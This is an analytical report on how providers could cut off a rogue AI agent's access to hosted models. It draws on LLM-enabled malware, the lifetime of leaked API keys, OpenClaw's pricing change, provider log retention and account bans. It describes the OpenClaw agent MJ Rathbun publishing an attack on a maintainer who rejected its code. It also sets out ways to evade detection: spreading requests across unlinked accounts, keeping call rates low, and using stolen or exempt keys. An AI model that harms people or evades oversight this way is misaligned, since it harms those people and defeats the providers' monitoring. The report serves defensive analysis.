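| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Code for the second stage | Probably a proof of concept | None recorded by Google |
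| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Taps and swipes on a phone | Android backdoor; Google found no infected apps in its store | Google disabled its assets |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | A choice from a fixed menu | Talos never saw it run against a live target | The sample held only placeholder keys |

LameHug, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY all used small or inexpensive models rather than the strongest ones available at the time. Their developers apparently cared more about keeping the model off the victim's machine than about frontier reasoning. A household-size model might well handle some of these tasks, such as choosing from a short menu. So although these programs depend heavily on a provider, they provide little evidence about whether a rogue agent would need a frontier model.

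A malware author can avoid depending on a hosted model by making the program much larger. PROMPTLOCK, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University, runs a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model on the infected machine. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes 10 GB of memory, so the prototype would be useless on many of the machines that a program like LameHug could attack.

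### One key in many copies

Anyone who obtains a copy of malware that carries an API key can extract the key and report it to the provider. When the provider revokes the key, every copy that uses it loses access to the model at once, including copies that nobody has found. PROMPTFLUX's hourly rewriting would not have prevented this, because each new version had to contain the same key.

Spreading makes a shared key more fragile. Suppose a program is on n machines, and each machine has a small chance q per day of yielding a copy to an analyst. Then:

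average days until the first copy reaches an analyst ≈ 1 ÷ (n × q)

If q is 0.1%, a program on 10 machines runs for about 100 days before an analyst gets a copy, and one on 1,000 machines runs for about a day. This value of q is invented, but the number of machines would have a similar effect on a rogue agent whose copies shared one account. The Toronto worm was designed to run its model on captured machines, so it doesn't depend on a shared key.

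Revoking malware's access to a hosted model leaves its other functions working. PROMPTSPY can still record a victim's PIN or lock pattern and take orders from its operators without Gemini, so the operators can do by hand some of what the model was doing. A rogue agent has no operator to take over, so it would have to fall back on its local model.

Some malware developers have planned for their API keys to be revoked. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key without reinstalling it, so replacing a revoked key takes only as long as getting another one. But the new key arrives through the operators' own server, which gives defenders a second place to block the malware.

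CLOSEDQUORUM spreads its requests across companies, and TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that it can keep operating if it loses one of them. If each route works for 5 days and then takes 1 day to replace, as in the earlier example, at least one of four independent routes would be open 99.9% of the time. But if all four keys are in one file, an analyst with a single copy can report them all at once, and availability falls back towards the 83% of a single route.

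Other malware uses the victim's own access to AI. NIK C2, a malware framework reported in October 2026, can fall back on victims' OpenAI keys (Mascellino, 2026, *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*). QUIETVAULT, which steals software developers' credentials, uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more secrets, and Google has observed it in real operations. Each infected machine may then use a different account, so revoking one key no longer stops every copy. Revoking a key also interrupts a genuine customer's work, which could make a provider more hesitant to do it. But most homes don't have an API key, so this approach probably suits attacks on developers and companies better than an agent spreading among household computers.

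Access can also end without any enforcement. MalTerminal, an early example of such malware, relied on an interface that OpenAI has since retired, so Fishbein's findings suggest it would now fail even with a valid key. PROMPTFLUX reduced this risk by always requesting the latest stable version of its model. A rogue agent that could read an error message and change its own settings would probably handle a retired interface or model better than either program.

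### How long embedded keys last

Measuring how quickly keys stop working would help estimate T, the average time that access lasts. Fishbein, a researcher at the security company Intezer, and Eran Segal of Kodem Security searched the archive of VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files for malware. They found 647 different keys for AI services and checked whether each was still valid, without sending any prompts. About 99.5% no longer worked.

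That figure can't be read as a survival rate for new keys. Fishbein describes the collection as skewed towards older samples, and an old key has had more time to expire, be replaced by its owner or be revoked. If keys fail at a constant rate, then:

share still working = e^(−age ÷ average life)

The same 0.5% survival is consistent with very different values of T, depending on how old the keys are:

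| Age of every key when checked (illustrative) | Average life that leaves 0.5% working |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 days |
| 1 year | 69 days |
| 2 years | 138 days |

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know when each key became public and when it stopped working. A single check long afterwards shows only that a key had stopped working by then.

Most of the keys also had nothing to do with malware. At least 65% of the files were Android apps, many with keys that developers had left in by mistake. One pirated Italian dictionary app contained 37 keys. A few files were malicious, including three copies of a well-known password-stealing tool, but the result mainly reflects accidental leaks in a public archive.

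Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and revoke any they find. Only three keys still worked, all from recent uploads, which fits this explanation but fits equally well if keys just stop working as they age. Such searches would not find an agent's key on a private computer until somebody uploaded a file containing it to VirusTotal.

Google's later reports include a more direct observation, an LLMjacking case in which a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours before someone revoked the credentials (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Revocation also seems to interrupt the resale of stolen access. One resale service has announced several outages, which *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) links to victims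 revoking their keys.

The botnet's day of access is a poor estimate of T for an agent that makes far fewer calls. At 100 escalations a day, the agent in the earlier budget would take 27 years to make one million calls. If the botnet was detected because of its call volume or the bill, such an agent could keep the same credentials for much longer. It could also get a lot of reasoning done in one day if it had enough questions ready.

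### What defenders can search for

Malware that gets its code from a model while running is harder to recognise by that code, which may differ each time. But the program needs a way to reach the model and instructions to send it, and the file often contains both from the start. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, relied on this when it searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for text in the format of model providers' keys. It reported finding more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys in SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*. Most were harmless leaks, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, so a key alone is a weak sign of malware.

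The researchers therefore also searched for embedded prompts and used a language model to check whether each one was malicious. They found MalTerminal, which used GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. SentinelOne says it may be the earliest known malware of its kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports that there is no evidence anyone deployed it, and it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests.

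A prompt found in malware can reveal the program's purpose, sometimes in plain language, before the model has written any harmful code. An API key identifies the provider and the account, so the provider can close the account and look for other requests from it. Cisco Talos's search tool also looks for other clues, such as the addresses of AI services and the logic that handles their replies. These clues helped with CLOSEDQUORUM, whose keys were placeholders that a provider could not have revoked.

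These searches would work less well on a rogue agent. Its harness could be the same free program that many households use for legitimate personal agents, and the agent would write new prompts as its work changed. HONESTCUE's innocent-looking requests already cause a similar problem. The agent would still need credentials to reach a hosted model, but analysts would have to find its device before they could search for them. They found much of this malware because somebody had uploaded it to a public scanner.

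All the HONESTCUE samples came from a single VirusTotal user, who may have been its author testing whether antivirus programs would detect it. Public malware collections probably overrepresent such tests and underrepresent malware that worked undetected.

### Who replaces the access

Google's tracker of 16 November describes exploit_agent, a system that relied less on human direction. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts found the framework running on a server, connected to several frontier and local models. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding a flaw and exploiting it, without human involvement.

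This work is hard enough for a stronger model to make a real difference, unlike choosing from CLOSEDQUORUM's menu. The framework also combines local and hosted models, although Help Net Security doesn't report how it divides the work between them. If the local models can do part of the work, revoking the hosted keys would slow the framework without stopping it. But a person had set up the server it ran on. A comment in the framework's settings labelled the API keys for a pilot of automated attacks, which suggests that somebody had supplied them for that purpose.

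Human operators can also reveal sensitive details in their prompts. An Iranian state group once asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's server and the script's encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. A rogue agent might be more careful about what it sends, though it would still have to give the remote model enough context to get a useful answer.

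In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals struggled to develop their own models and relied on established commercial ones such as Gemini. This is good evidence that providers matter to attackers, but it doesn't show how well an agent would function by itself after losing an account. PROMPTSPY's replacement keys come from its operators. NIK C2 comes closer to replacing its own access, because it can switch to a key on the victim's machine if there is one. An agent that has to open a new account must pass the provider's checks, and none of these programs was built to do that.

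## Personal agents on home computers and a provider's change of terms

Many people now run lawful AI agents that store their memory on a home computer and do their reasoning on a company's servers. These agents share much of the rogue agent's design, but their owners pay for access and can switch them off. In April 2026 Anthropic abruptly changed the terms on which thousands of these agents used its models. The change provides useful evidence about what happens when a remote model becomes harder or more expensive for an agent to use.

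### What OpenClaw keeps on the device

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in November 2025. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Stars are more like bookmarks than installations, so the article's estimate of more than 135,000 running copies in early April is a better measure of use, though the article gives no source for it.

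The part that runs on the owner's device is a program called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it stores memory files, past sessions, settings and the credentials for the agent's accounts there. The memory is plain text, with a file of notes for each day and a separate file for facts worth keeping. The Gateway also runs the agent's tools and scheduled jobs. The jobs survive a restart but don't run while the Gateway is off.

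Each prompt goes to the company that hosts the model, and chat messages pass through services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent's memory can also depend partly on a remote company. OpenClaw needs a second kind of model to search its notes by meaning, and it looks for a key to a hosted one unless the owner has set up a local one. Without either, search by meaning stays off. An agent that lost its account could therefore still have all its notes but be worse at finding things in them.

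FitzGerald points out that owners can change the main model with a one-line command. They can also give each scheduled job a different model and name a fallback in case one provider fails. OpenClaw's FAQ covers whether an owner can use MiniMax, a cheap hosted model, by default and OpenAI for complex tasks. This arrangement divides the work as a split design does, except that both models are remote.

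OpenClaw often runs on personal computers. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), thinks many people install it on a laptop without isolating it from anything else. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, was running it on a Mac mini when it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. People who have the machine at home can stop an agent without a provider's help, as long as they know the agent is there.

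Krebs also describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on thousands of people's systems without their knowledge or consent. The harness had full access to each system, but Krebs doesn't report whether any of the copies could reach a model.

Personal agents also put more credentials in homes, including API keys, which most homes wouldn't otherwise have. Jamieson O'Reilly, who criticised the replication experiments for using easy targets, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. A badly configured page reveals every credential the agent uses, including those keys.

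### Running it on local models

OpenClaw can work without a hosted model, but its *Local Models* documentation recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent set of graphics cards, which cost about $30,000 or more. It describes a single 24 GB card as adequate only for lighter prompts, partly because small cards can't hold enough context.

The other reason is security. Small or heavily compressed models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hidden text in an email or web page gives the agent new instructions. A rogue agent that fell back on a small local model would have the same weakness, which people trying to stop it could exploit.

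NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* has much lower requirements. It recommends a model with 4 billion parameters for graphics cards with 6 to 8 GB of memory, 9 or 12 billion for 12 to 16 GB, and 27 billion for 24 GB or more, all with room for at least 32,000 tokens of context. But NVIDIA sells the cards, and the models it recommends may not be good at the work.

*RealClawBench* (2026) gives a better idea of what owners would lose. Its 281 tasks come from real OpenClaw sessions, and the paper reports that the mix of tasks stayed close to that of a sample of 76,155 sessions. The two cheapest of the 14 models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 120B, trailed the best ones by more than 20 percentage points. Even Gemma 4 31B, the smaller of the two, is too large for the graphics memory of most home computers. The models NVIDIA suggests for ordinary cards would probably do worse.

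Nobody appears to have counted how many OpenClaw users rely on local models. Usage figures come mostly from hosted services, which can't track models run on users' own machines.

### The change of 4 April 2026

On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering outside tools such as OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) reproduces his post. Until then, people who paid a flat $20 to $200 a month could connect OpenClaw to their plan and run it around the clock. Afterwards, they could still use Claude but had to pay for OpenClaw's usage separately, through add-on bundles or an API key.

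In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic said it changed its terms because outside tools put an "outsized strain" on its systems. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own tools reuse cached text heavily, while outside tools often made Anthropic process the same text again.

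Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, suspected a competitive motive and accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features before locking out open-source software. The timing makes this somewhat plausible. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), Cherny had contributed code to make OpenClaw's caching more efficient, which lowered the bill for anyone who stayed. Anthropic was also still willing to sell these agents access, and it offered a credit worth one month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on bundles, and refunds.

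The Next Web reports that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times as high as before. As a rough check, consider the agent in the earlier budget, which takes 1,000 steps a day. At the $5 and $25 per million tokens that the aggregator OpenRouter listed for Claude Opus 4.6, it would cost $2,250 a month without caching, or 11 times the price of a $200 plan. A tenfold rise is therefore believable for a busy agent, but a fiftyfold rise would require an extreme one that takes a step about every 20 seconds.

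Other figures in the same article are harder to accept. The Next Web puts a full day's autonomous use at $1,000 to $5,000. At that rate, a month's use would cost at least 150 times as much as a $200 monthly plan. The article also gives API prices for Opus 4.6 at three times those OpenRouter listed, so any estimate based on its prices would be too high.

For a natural experiment, the change was also untidy, because Anthropic altered its rules several times in 2026:

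| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Changed a server setting, after which OpenClaw and similar tools stopped working with subscriptions |
| Mid-February | Restricted subscription logins to its own products in its terms |
| 4 April | Began charging separately for outside tools |
| Mid-May | Announced a separate monthly credit for agents, worth $20 to $200, to start on 15 June |
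| 15 June | Paused that plan |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans |

The first two entries come from 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), which also reports that the June pause came two hours after the new credits were due to begin. The early block was closer to a ban than anything that happened in April, but it evidently didn't hold, since so many people were using OpenClaw with their subscriptions by April. Still, some owners had had months of warning that the arrangement might end.

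It is unclear how long the April rule lasted in practice. In June, Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) stated that outside apps still drew on subscribers' plan limits. But in July, the blog post Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduced a warning in another outside tool that such use was "billed per token". The two statements may concern different ways of connecting to Claude.

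### Where the agents went

An owner who lost the flat rate could pay more, change provider, run a local model or stop using the agent. No published count shows how many did each. The nearest substitute comes from OpenRouter, which sells many companies' models through one account and publishes the number of tokens that OpenClaw users send through it. But agents on Claude subscriptions weren't using OpenRouter in the first place, so its figures would miss most of what their owners did next:

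| What the owner did after 4 April | Effect on OpenRouter's figures |
|---|---|
| Paid Anthropic for extra usage or an API key | None |
| Bought Claude through OpenRouter | More Claude tokens |
| Chose another model on OpenRouter | More tokens for that model |
| Subscribed directly to another company | None |
| Ran a local model | None |
| Stopped using OpenClaw | None |

With that limit in mind, the figures show that what OpenClaw users bought changed greatly. The percentages below are shares of all tokens going to the 20 most-used models, from the May and November editions of OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026).

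| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the top 20 models over 30 days | 7.8 trillion | 11.4 trillion |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 23% | 2% |
| Google's Gemini models | 12% | Under 1% |
| Most-used model | GLM 5 Turbo, 11% | Step 5 Preview, 51% |

The arrival of cheap models that were good enough for ordinary work is a more likely cause of the fall in Claude's share than the April change. The timing of the change doesn't fit well, because Claude still had almost a quarter of the tokens a month later. Gemini's share also fell steeply, which Anthropic's billing rules can't explain. Users also change models quickly for other reasons. In early December, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed Step 5 Preview at 3 trillion tokens, down from 5.75 trillion in the OpenRouter ranking for November.

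OpenRouter cautions that its rankings measure use, not quality. They also don't measure how much an agent depends on a model. An owner might give thousands of routine steps to a cheap model and send Claude only a few hard questions each day. Claude's share of the tokens would be tiny, but losing access to Claude could still hurt the agent's work. Claude's share of spending was probably much larger than its share of tokens, since in May Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost ten times as much per input token as MiniMax M2.7, the second most popular model.

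There is little sign that large numbers of people stopped using OpenClaw. The blog post *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* claims that search interest fell almost immediately once cheap access ended, but people search most for software they haven't yet installed. OpenClaw's total on OpenRouter rose from 6.95 trillion tokens in May to 10.5 trillion in early December. Former Claude subscribers and new users could each account for some of that rise. The Information also cites data from npm, a library of software packages, as evidence that OpenClaw remained in heavy use.

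Other companies quickly offered alternatives. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free use of Codex, its coding agent, as Anthropic announced its May credits. Some of Anthropic's critics on X claimed to be switching, but angry replies are weak evidence that anyone did. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* described replacing Claude with either hosted open-weight models, for the quickest return to a capable agent, or a local model, for privacy and no API bill.

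Switching models takes one command, but the agent may do worse afterwards. In *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% with OpenClaw, the best of 19 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.7%, about 70% of Claude's score, at an average cost of 20 cents a task. The fit between model and harness also matters, since one model's score differed by 18 points between two other harnesses. Steinberger built OpenClaw around Claude, so some users may have lost more by switching than they would expect from a general ranking of models.

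### A price rise compared with a ban

After 4 April, an owner could get the same model back by paying more, whereas a banned customer has to find another account or another model. The episode therefore shows that a harness can keep working after it loses cheap access to its main model, but not how well it would work if a provider were trying to block it.

The owners also did the difficult part of switching, since they had payment cards, could pass identity checks and chose the new AI model. In the earlier model of interrupted access, R, the time needed to replace lost access, could be a few minutes for someone who already had an account elsewhere. An agent without an owner would have to open and pay for the account itself, so even if every OpenClaw user had switched in an afternoon, we would learn little about how long a rogue agent would take.

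A later event came closer to a ban. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered restrictions that stopped people in other countries from using it. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reports that access returned around the start of July and that Anthropic then moved the model to pay-per-use billing. While the restrictions lasted, users abroad couldn't regain access by paying Anthropic more. They could still use other companies' models, so even this event tested the loss of one model rather than the loss of all remote reasoning.

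The April change may matter more to a rogue agent for removing a large subsidy. VentureBeat reports that a $20 subscription could power agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API. A household device might earn $10 a month from sharing bandwidth, so devices in two households could have paid for one subscription. If the subscription provided $300 worth of calls, that would be 2,500 calls at 12 cents each, the price of a Fable 5.2 call in the earlier budget. Without the subsidy, $20 buys about 167. Ending flat-rate access therefore makes frontier reasoning harder to afford for an agent with a small income, unless it needs very few calls.

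### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer rejected it, and the agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. He describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

Someone later came forward anonymously as the agent's operator and described it as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the operator's files). It scheduled most of its own work, and the operator usually sent it replies of five to ten words. The operator also reported switching between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. After the attack was published, the operator left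 the agent running for six more days and did not explain why.

Nobody has verified this account. The maintainer considered how much of the attack was the agent's own doing and gave these odds:

- 75% that the agent wrote and published it without direction or approval
- 20% that the operator directed or approved it
- 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI agent

His evidence for the first possibility includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have written. But he had no logs of the agent's private activity, and the operator could have sent it instructions throughout. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, but none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

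If the operator's account is true, using several providers would have made the agent's overall behaviour harder for any one of them to recognise. But the request to write the post had to include whom it was about and what the quarrel was, so one provider probably received enough to recognise the attack. The post could still have been online before anyone there read the request. Closing the account would then have prevented further posts but not removed that one.

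The Shamblog doesn't mention any provider trying to cut the agent off, and the operator could have stopped it at any time, so the six days are not evidence that it survived such an attempt. The maintainer thinks the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop the agent. The maintainer asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account later went quiet.

The case also provides little evidence about household devices, because it is unknown whether the virtual machine was on a home computer or a rented server. MJ Rathbun is better evidence of how an agent can cause harm under very light supervision than of how a rogue agent would survive without an owner.

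### Why ordinary users want exchangeable models

Spreading an agent's work among several providers is also ordinary privacy advice. FitzGerald recommends rotating between them so that no company collects a complete record of a person's life, and using a local model for the most sensitive tasks. A personal agent may read its owner's messages, calendar and medical records. A company that had all of this could use it for advertising, and OpenAI has already introduced ads in ChatGPT.

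Rotating among providers protects privacy best when each company receives different information about the owner, which requires the harness to be selective about what it sends. If the harness puts the same private fact into every prompt, using four providers gives that fact to four companies instead of one.

Being able to swap models also makes it easier to leave a provider. An agent becomes more useful as it learns its owner's habits, but if the provider keeps what the agent has learned, an owner who leaves has to start over. When Anthropic changed its terms, people running OpenClaw could switch to another model without losing what their agents had learned.

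Being able to leave may also protect users from biased advice. FitzGerald compares agents with Google's search engine. Google was fined €2.4 billion for using it to favour its own shopping service. A search page at least shows alternatives, but an agent may present a single recommendation without showing what it left out.

The main counterargument is security. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher quoted in IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, thinks OpenClaw challenges the idea that one company must control an agent's model, memory and tools. She still thinks such control is important in some settings, particularly at work. FitzGerald also accepts that a modular agent leaves more of the security to its user. Users can get this badly wrong, as the exposed control pages that O'Reilly found show.

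Changing provider can also mean relying on one the user trusts less. Marble (2026), in *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, is less comfortable sending confidential work to the companies that host open models than to Anthropic or OpenAI. Running a model at home avoids this problem but is usually some combination of expensive, complicated and slow. Marble decided to switch anyway because Claude had begun to require identity verification.

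That objection is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain rogue agents. Identity checks could delay a rogue agent in replacing a closed account, but they also take away some of the privacy lawful users want. Making memory portable creates less conflict. FitzGerald wants users to have a right to export their agent's memories, conversations and files in standard formats. This would greatly help users whose agents' memories are on a company's servers, while giving little to a rogue agent that already keeps its memory on the device.

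## What providers can see, and how fast they act

To cut off a rogue agent in time, a provider has to distinguish it from other customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish a lot about what they log, and Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it closes. All three reveal much less about how long misuse lasts before they notice it.

### What reaches the provider

Suppose a rogue agent on a family's computer asks a hosted model to repair a program that keeps crashing. The provider sees the text of the exchange and the account used. A 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* lists other data that Google may collect from paying customers, including billing history, the number of tokens in each prompt and response, safety filter triggers, device identifiers and IP addresses.

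IP addresses, payment details and the timing of requests can reveal more than the text of the requests. A request from one home's IP address looks ordinary, but if fifty copies of the agent run in different homes and share an API key, the provider sees one account sending requests from fifty homes. Separate accounts would remove that clue but might create others, such as a shared payment card or requests that always arrive together.

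A provider can't see work done on the device unless the harness sends it, even when the agent uses some of the provider's own tools. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the company's command-line and memory tools, for example, run in the customer's environment. A provider therefore knows what advice its model gave but often not what the agent did with it. If the crashing program was meant for breaking into a neighbour's router, the request might not show that. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that harmless-looking requests to a safe model can contribute to a harmful task.

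### How long providers keep requests

One request may reveal little, so a provider often has to look for a pattern across many requests, which usually means storing them. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar practice for the Gemini API. Google Cloud sells Google's and other companies' models under different rules, described in its *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a special rule for the company's most capable models.

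| Service | What the company keeps | How long | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable and Mythos, version 5 onwards | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | A temporary exemption for some business customers |
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs, which may contain prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can keep their text out of the logs |
| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, added context and answers | 55 days | None listed |
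| Google Cloud: most of Google's own models | Prompts it logs after its classifiers detect suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud: Claude Fable and Mythos; OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer exempts |

All three companies can keep some data longer when the law requires it or during an investigation. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to business customers. These records can outlast the account, which could help Anthropic recognise an agent that returns under another name.

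For its less capable models, Anthropic states that it doesn't keep conversation content by default, but its account settings describe 30 days as standard retention, so its actual practice is unclear. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for the open-weight models it hosts. A rogue agent that can manage with an open-weight model may therefore leave less evidence than one that needs Fable.

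Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026, because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Many businesses objected. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and that banks, law firms and healthcare providers couldn't adopt them without breaking privacy rules. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. Eligible businesses can use Fable without retention until that system is ready.

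The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. So if a rogue agent used an ordinary personal account, Anthropic would keep its text for at least a month. If the agent used a key stolen from an exempt business, that business's exemption might cover it.

A month of logs may contain little from a cautious agent. An agent that escalates 100 times a day leaves 3,000 requests in 30 days, while one that escalates twice a day leaves 60. If the second agent spreads its requests evenly over ten accounts that the provider hasn't linked, each account shows only six.

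### From a flag to a ban

Google describes its enforcement steps most plainly. Automated systems scan API use for prohibited content. If suspicious activity continues in a project, authorised Google employees may review the project. Google may then email the customer, limit or suspend access and, as a last resort, close the account permanently. Customers can appeal a suspension or closure.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process, in which investigators also follow leads from partners and public sources and try to identify who is behind the activity. That last step may fail with a rogue agent, because there may be no person directing it.

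If the agent opened the account itself, an email from the provider would alert it, and it could move its work elsewhere. If the agent is using a stolen key, the email would go to the real customer, who could revoke the key within minutes.

Providers have recently put more effort into linking requests to one another. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately is not enough, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. The company's new system for businesses analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's own staff, and Anthropic's employees don't have to review them.

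OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a comparable system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of safeguards or an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act.

These designs protect customers' privacy but could slow the response to a stolen key. With Anthropic's system, the speed of the response depends largely on how soon someone at the victim company reads the alert. OpenAI can act by itself, but its staff can't check the alert against the text unless the customer shares that text. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a typical delay.

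An agent's own behaviour also affects how long it lasts. Suppose that screening has a small, independent chance d of flagging each request, and that the agent sends r requests a day. Then:

average days until the first flag = 1 ÷ (d × r)

If each request has a 0.1% chance of being flagged (an invented figure), an agent that sends 100 requests a day will wait 10 days on average for its first flag, while one that sends two a day will wait 500. An agent with a better local model needs fewer remote calls, so it is also harder to catch.

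The provider could make its screening more sensitive, but then it would flag more innocent customers. Suppose that 1,000 of its 10 million accounts belong to rogue agents, and that a detector flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the others:

share of flags that are correct = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) = 8%

If the provider bans every flagged account immediately, it cuts off about 10,000 ordinary customers. If employees check each case first, the 900 agents keep their access while they wait.

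### Bans and what followed them

Large providers routinely close accounts. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. These totals include people who used Claude from unsupported countries as well as those who broke its usage policy. The rise could reflect more users, more abuse or better detection. Like the dead keys in old malware, the totals don't show how long access lasted before it ended.

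A smaller set of bans was for activity closer to what a rogue agent might do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations. After the analysis, it extended its detection to cover the risky behaviours it had identified.

The best evidence of what happens after a ban comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

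| Company | Exchanges | What helped Anthropic identify it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

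Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't report when any of the campaigns began, so the time before detection is unknown.

Bans did not end this kind of access. The companies bought it from proxy services that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, in one case more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the service switched to another. With so many accounts ready, the time needed to replace lost access (R in the earlier availability model) is close to zero. A rogue agent would need a supplier like this to replace access as quickly.

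The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A rogue agent would reach that number in a week at 100 escalations a day, or in 11 months at two a day. The number varied widely between accounts, and the average doesn't show when Anthropic intervenes. Still, an agent could do a good deal of planning in 670 exchanges.

Anthropic identified the campaigns partly by their prompts, which were repetitive, extremely numerous and focused on a few abilities. A single agent asking occasional, varied questions would show none of these signs, so shared payment methods are a more promising clue.

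Google Threat Intelligence Group reports much quicker detection of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Gemini normally summarises. Google's systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. The group also says that Google's defences against distillation can degrade the performance of a model trained on the answers. A provider could therefore give a rogue agent less useful answers instead of closing its account, and the agent might not realise that it needed to switch.

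Other cases in the same report suggest that Google acted more slowly. A China-based group that Google calls UNC795 used Gemini several days a week throughout its attacks to fix code and do research. Gemini refused to build prohibited tools, and Google eventually disabled the group's assets. This regular use suggests that the group kept its access for weeks, even though its activity triggered safety systems.

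Another group, UNC6418, used Gemini to look for sensitive credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards it sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had looked up, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Google disabled this group's assets too, but the group already had its list of targets.

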